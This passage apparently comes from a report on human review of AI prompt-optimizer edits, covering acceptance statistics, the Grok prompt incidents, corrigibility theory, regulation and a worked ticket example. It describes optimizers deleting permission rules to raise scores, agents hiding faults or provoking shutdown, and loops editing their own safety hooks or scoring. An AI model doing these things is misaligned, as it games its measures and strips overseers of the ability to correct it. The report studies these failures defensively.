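The ticket company's earlier comparison, in which the new prompt fixed 12 tickets and broke 5, gives

1.5¹² × 0.5⁵ ≈ 4.1,

so the company should keep testing. With 18 fixed and 6 broken, the stake would be about 23, enough to accept the new prompt.

This limits the risk for one edit. To limit the total risk over an endless series, the company can allow a risk of 5% / (k(k + 1)) for edit number k, which is 2.5% for the first edit, 0.83% for the second, and 0.42% for the third. These risks never add up to more than 5%. However, later edits need much stronger evidence, so the loop may reject small but real improvements.

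*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an acceptance rule with the same aim. The rule also corrects for how a new version can change the situations it handles. For example, if the company's assistant starts paying refunds immediately, more customers may ask for them, and the old test tickets will no longer resemble the new ones.

Better statistics cannot detect changes in something the tests do not measure. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), a program outside the agent decides which of the agent's changes to keep. A change must improve results on the target cases without worsening them on a protected set, and the program retests the accumulated changes together. The paper acknowledges that its measurements cover the reliability of the agent's work, not the agent's values. In So and colleagues' experiments, adding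 test cases did not prevent the deletion of the instruction to ask permission, because deleting it actually raised the score.

Testing each edit separately can also miss gradual damage. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that rejects an edit if a previously solved task then fails. Each task gets two attempts, and one success is enough to pass. The system accepted five similar edits in a row. A sixth then lowered performance by 14%, although no single edit had broken the rule.

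This may be partly because the test allows two attempts. If the success rate on a task falls from 90% to 60% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in two falls only from 99% to 84%, so the test will usually miss the decline. A person who read each edit separately would probably have missed it too. The remedy for both is to regularly compare the current version with the last one that people examined thoroughly, not only with the one before it.

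### The case for reviewing by possible harm

Many developers ask for human review only of changes that could do serious damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a person approve any new skill for use in healthcare, finance or law, and that agents write skills using only tools they already have permission to use, so that a new skill cannot extend what the agent can do. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026), which optimizes the program code around a model, has the user approve structural changes, such as a new tool or a different form of memory, before the optimization rounds begin. HarnessX can require approval for edits above a set risk level, though its developers did not use this option in their experiments.

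Reviewing only the risky edits saves people from reading hundreds of harmless ones, but somebody has to decide which edits are harmless. The size of an edit is a poor guide, because changing one word can remove a prohibition. The optimizer model should not classify its own edits, because the loop would favour dangerous edits that looked routine. A company can avoid both problems by classifying prompts according to what the system can do. For example, a person reviews every edit to the prompt of a system that can issue refunds, however minor the edit looks. When a system can only suggest a category for staff to confirm, edits to its prompt can be used once they pass tests.

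*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own program. When a change improves the score by more than a set amount, the system holds it for human review. This rule would probably have caught Wahi's vocabulary preamble, which more than tripled a pass rate, but missed the placeholder prompt, which reduced the error by only 4%. An unusually large gain is therefore a good reason to review an edit, but edits with small gains can need review too.

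A prompt can also be easy to read and still have surprising effects, so a reviewer should not rely on the text alone. The reviewer should see the old and new wording next to the test cases on which the two prompts gave different answers. If the prompt guides a system that can take consequential actions, these should include difficult cases that the optimizer model has never used.

### What a few lines did to Grok

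In 2025, prompt edits at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed how much a few lines can change a model's behavior. People made these edits, so the incidents don't show how often an optimizer would write something similar.

In February, users discovered that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone. On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt that told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's existing review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor the bot's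 answers around the clock.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI traced the posts to an update to the software that supplied the bot's instructions. The update was active for 16 hours. The lines at fault told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. To find them, xAI's engineers had to run experiments with different parts of the instructions removed.

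A reader would have recognized the February and May instructions as political interventions, so an enforced review could have stopped both. The May incident also shows that a review policy is weak if someone with access can bypass it. At Argonne, the account that drafts a change cannot install it, which is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone following the policy.

The July lines would have been harder to catch in review. It is unclear from xAI's account whether anyone reviewed them, but a reviewer could easily have approved an instruction to match the tone of a conversation. The instruction was dangerous because some of the posts Grok answered were extremist. Testing it on a few hundred real posts, including hostile ones, would have been more likely to reveal the problem than another careful reading.

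### Keeping a self-modifying system correctable

The more general argument for outside approval comes from research on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out at least four conditions for a corrigible agent. It tolerates or helps attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

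The fourth condition matters most for a system that edits its own prompt. A system that can change its instructions can also change the ones that keep it correctable. It may then lack the instruction to accept correction, so nobody can rely on it to restore what it changed. Someone outside the loop therefore has to approve each change before it is installed.

Soares and colleagues had a more capable kind of agent in mind, one that chooses actions to maximize a utility function, a number for how good each outcome is. By default, such an agent has a reason to resist correction, because it will achieve less of its current goal if somebody replaces that goal. They tried to remove this reason in a simple model. The agent acts, the programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. It receives its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward c for shutting down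 if somebody does. For a first action a, the expected utility is

E[U; a] = p(not pressed; a) × v(a) + p(pressed; a) × c,

where v(a) is the value of the agent's ordinary work.

Suppose the work is worth 10 points and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can give up 1 point to either hide a fault, which lowers that probability to 0.1, or misbehave on purpose, which raises it to 0.9.

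| Reward for shutting down (c) | Work normally | Hide the fault | Provoke a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent hides the fault if the reward is low and misbehaves to get itself shut down if the reward is high. It works normally only if the reward, c, is between 7.75 and 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove the general result and show that a carefully chosen reward removes both incentives in this simple model. They did not find a design that met all their conditions.

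A company that adds points to the score when the model asks staff has a similar problem. If it adds too few points, the loop drops the instruction to ask, and if it adds too many, the loop favours prompts that make the model ask about everything. The separate pass-or-fail test described earlier avoids having to find the right number.

#### Objections to the argument

The argument for human approval applies even if a model has no motive to resist correction. A prompt loop could delete an instruction to stop simply because the deletion raised the score, which would make the system harder to correct. Current loops are not agents with such a motive, and an operator can usually just stop them. Soares and colleagues likewise accepted that programmers could stop and modify the systems of their time at will.

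Soares and colleagues would also object that approval is the wrong kind of solution. They wanted an agent with no incentive to resist, and thought it unwise to build one that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". Approval only restrains the system, which is a serious limit if an agent is clever enough to deceive its reviewers, but a much smaller one for a frozen model that cannot write to the file containing its prompt. Approval can stop a known kind of damage in such a system, though it doesn't make the system fully corrigible, which nobody yet knows how to do.

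Later researchers have tried to build in an incentive to accept updates. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) has the agent predict the reward it would get if it could prevent updates at no cost, then choose each action by that prediction without planning further ahead. The agent gains nothing by actually preventing an update, because the prediction already assumes that it could. Hudson reports that this produced corrigible behaviour in small simulated worlds and in language models given the method in their prompts. But a prompt optimizer could delete or weaken that text, so the text would need to be protected from the optimization loop.

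*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims a proof that covers agents that modify themselves. It ranks obedience, access to the off switch, honesty and limited side effects above the task, so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on any of them, which an average score can't guarantee. But the proof depends on measuring those qualities accurately, and the paper acknowledges that doing so in agents that work for hours will need better data.

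*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) adds that good behaviour today is not enough if a system can change whether later corrections will work, so it calls for "teachability" as well as compliance. A company can test for teachability before it approves a prompt by adding a correction, such as "From today, do not refund disputed charges", and checking whether the model obeys. If the optimized prompt emphasizes closing tickets so strongly that the model ignores the new instruction, the prompt has made the system harder to correct, even if every old rule is still there.

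### Changes to the loop itself

The argument is stronger for the parts of the loop that decide which prompts survive. A bad task prompt affects the answers written under it until somebody replaces it, but a bad score, judge or acceptance rule affects the choice of every later prompt and spoils the evidence a reviewer would use to notice the problem. If a loop can lower its own standard for accepting edits, any other protection that depends on that standard can fail without a further change.

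Infinity Machine keeps its scoring program and hidden test cases where the agents cannot access them, and rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file. Agents can propose new evaluators, but these normally have no effect until a person approves them. In autonomous mode, the system approves an evaluator itself after three checks. It tries the evaluator on cases with known results, has a model search for ways to exploit it, and has an independent checker review the final result without seeing the earlier verdict. These checks are sensible tests of whether an evaluator works as intended, but they cannot establish whether it measures what the company cares about, so a person should still approve the first version and any change in its purpose.

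Mutation prompts are less dangerous than scores if the rest of the loop is fixed. A poor mutation prompt produces poor candidate prompts, but they still have to pass the same tests and approval. A person therefore doesn't need to approve every new mutation prompt in a system like Promptbreeder, which may write hundreds of them. Approval is necessary if the mutation prompt contains a safeguard, such as "Do not alter the refund rule", or if the loop puts its winning prompts into use automatically.

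Some optimizers can change much more than wording. The optimizer in *VERSE* (2026) can rewrite its own system prompts, skills and hooks. A hook is code that runs at a fixed point, for example to check a tool call before it happens. If a safety check is a hook, the optimizer can edit it. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* recommends keeping safeguards outside everything the agent can modify and reviewing the evolved code before use.

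Approval should also apply only to the exact system that the person examined. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying an agent's credentials to a hash, a short code computed from its system prompt, model, tools and memory. Changing any of these changes the hash, so the agent loses its access until somebody authorizes it again. An agent whose memory changes with every conversation would need constant reauthorization. A company could instead leave memory out of the hash and check it separately. Including the model is sensible because the same prompt can lead two models to behave very differently.

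### What the commercial tools do

Most commercial optimizers propose a prompt and let the developer decide whether to use it, but they differ in how much they encourage the developer to read it.

| Tool | What the optimizer produces | How the new prompt goes into use |
|---|---|---|
| DSPy with GEPA | A program with new instructions | The developer saves the program and loads it |
| OpenAI's prompt optimizer | A new version in a separate tab | The user tests it and decides whether to use it |
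| OpenAI's example of a self-evolving agent | A new baseline prompt | The loop installs it when it reaches the target score |
| Microsoft's Agent Optimizer | Ranked candidates with their scores | The developer chooses one and deploys it |
| Microsoft's Prompt Optimizer | Rewritten instructions, with a reason for each change | The user applies them with one click |
| Amazon's AgentCore | A recommended prompt or tool description | The developer tests the new version and promotes it |
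| Google's Vertex AI prompt optimizer, as of 2025 | Files with prompts and their scores | The customer copies a prompt into the application |

OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* gives the clearest advice, telling users always to evaluate and manually review an optimized prompt before production because it may do worse on particular inputs. OpenAI plans to shut down the dataset-based version of the optimizer and its evaluation platform on November 30, 2026.

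OpenAI's tutorial *Self-Evolving Agents* shows a loop with less supervision, for an agent that summarizes documents drug companies submit to regulators. The loop revises the prompt until its score passes a target such as 0.8, then makes that version the new baseline. It alerts engineers only if it runs out of attempts. The tutorial recommends human feedback for production, but the automatic part is easy to copy without it.

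The tutorial's scoring code shows why copying it would be risky. One check rewards summaries that keep the chemical names from the source, and it searches for each name as a string. The list of names includes "P", the symbol for phosphorus, so any capital P in the source counts as a chemical, and the summary gets credit for keeping it if it contains a capital P anywhere. The flaw is small and three other checks contribute to the score, but a reviewer has to read the scoring code, not just the winning prompt, to find it.

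In DSPy's workflow, the developer saves the optimized program and then looks at how the prompt changed, but nothing enforces this review. The DSPy guide also suggests rerunning the optimizer when a new model appears, so a company that follows it will need to review the prompt again each time.

Microsoft's developers have a person decide whether to deploy a candidate after the candidates are ranked: "The optimizer proposes; the developer decides." But according to Microsoft, a single command can promote the winner to the live agent, so the decision can be very quick. Microsoft's Prompt Optimizer gives reasons for each changed paragraph, which help a reader find the changes. However, a model writes these reasons, and they don't prove that a change works as described.

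Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns in its *Recommendations* that language models write the proposed prompts and that customers should review and test them. AWS stores the revised prompt as a new version, so the old one remains available. Customers can then run an A/B test, which sends part of the live traffic to each version and compares the results. The test gives much better evidence than a small set of old cases, but real users are already receiving the new prompt's answers. Any human approval should therefore come before the A/B test, because approval afterward would be too late if the prompt reveals private data.

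AWS's *Introducing the agent performance loop* describes a future version of the loop in which a drop in quality starts optimization and testing without a developer. The result would wait in a review queue until a person decided whether to release it. This seems a good division of labour for continuous loops, as long as the automatic tests don't expose customers to an unapproved prompt.

### European and American rules on planned changes

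The EU's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices both let developers change a regulated system without a new assessment each time, if they planned the changes and had the plan assessed in advance. Neither was written with prompt optimizers in mind.

The AI Act's strictest general duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must show in a conformity assessment that it meets requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a later change that the assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and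 documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

How this applies to a prompt is unsettled. Rewriting a prompt changes no weights, but it could make a recruitment system reject different people, so its effect could easily be substantial. A provider might argue that updating the prompt with an optimizer is a form of continued learning that the original assessment covered. Since nobody can list in advance the sentences an optimizer will write, the provider would probably have to describe limits instead, such as which passages may change, which tests each version must pass and how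 far the results may move. It is unclear under the Act whether such limits are specific enough.

A company that buys a high-risk system and optimizes its prompt could also take on new duties, because under Article 25 a customer who makes a substantial modification legally becomes the provider. The Act's separate rule on human oversight requires that people can supervise and stop the system in use, but not that they approve every edit.

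The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Under its final guidance of December 2024, reissued in August 2025, the plan describes the intended modifications and how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Modifications can be automatic if the plan covers them.

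Much of the guidance concerns retraining a model on new data, which a prompt loop doesn't do, but a manufacturer could still use the same structure. For a device that drafts radiology reports, the plan might allow an optimizer to revise the wording and layout instructions, require every version to pass a test on a fixed set of scans, and forbid changes to the rule that a doctor must confirm each finding. It is uncertain whether the FDA would accept a plan for open-ended text edits, since the agency expects modifications specific enough to test.

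In both systems, experts examine the limits and tests once, and individual edits can then proceed within them. This is similar to reviewing changes according to how much harm they could do. It also means the limits and tests need more scrutiny than any single prompt.

### Four edits to the ticket prompts

The ticket company can apply the same reasoning to its sorter, which suggests a category to staff, and its billing assistant, which can issue refunds. The edits and numbers in this example are invented.

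| Proposed edit | What the reviewer sees | What the company tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sorter's rule becomes "Sort by the action the customer is asking for" | A log of the old and new wording, after release | New tickets, and required cases for leaving doubtful tickets to staff | Install it automatically if it passes |
| The billing assistant gets the instruction "Look up the invoice before you answer" | The tool's permissions, and a record of every lookup in the tests | Tickets that quote another customer's invoice number | Approve it only if the software blocks access to other accounts |
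| The optimizer deletes "Ask a member of staff before you issue a refund" | The deleted rule, its owner and the reason for it | Disputed refunds, with and without the rule | Restore the rule |
| The optimizer changes its mutation prompt or its score | The full settings of the loop, and the old candidates ranked by both scores | Answers that staff have already judged good or bad | Pause the loop until a person approves |

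The new wording for the sorter needs the least attention because staff confirm each category, so a mistake does little harm and staff soon notice it. The company still reads a sample of these edits every month and compares the current prompt with the last one that a person approved. If the sorter later starts closing tickets without staff, this edit will no longer qualify for automatic approval.

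The lookup instruction could improve the answers a great deal, but its safety depends on the software behind the tool. If the tool returns any invoice whose number appears in a ticket, a customer who quotes someone else's invoice number can obtain that person's billing details. Forbidding this in the prompt would help, but the optimizer might later weaken the rule. The reviewer asks an engineer to restrict the tool to the customer's own account, and approves the instruction only after a test with other customers' invoice numbers returns nothing.

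Deleting the refund rule raises the share of tickets closed in one reply from 80% to 88%, because tickets no longer wait for staff. In tests, the model may still ask for approval by default without the rule, as So and colleagues' shop assistant did. Neither result justifies letting the optimizer remove the rule. The finance department introduced it to prevent fraud, and only finance can decide whether faster answers are worth the risk. If finance accepts the risk, it might allow automatic refunds below €20 and keep the rule for larger amounts. A person would then write the new limit into a part of the prompt that the optimizer cannot edit.

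The change to the loop has two parts. The optimizer replaces the mutation prompt "Make a variant of the prompt" with "Remove anything that delays closing a ticket", and proposes to count every ticket left for staff as a failure. The reviewer can allow a trial of the new mutation prompt on a copy of the system, with the old score and the refund rule locked, because the old tests will still apply to the prompts it produces. The new score needs a stricter review, so the company uses it to re-rank 40 earlier prompts. The new winner answers doubtful tickets that the old winner left for staff. The reviewer rejects the score because it would reward the assistant for guessing in cases where the company wants a person to decide.
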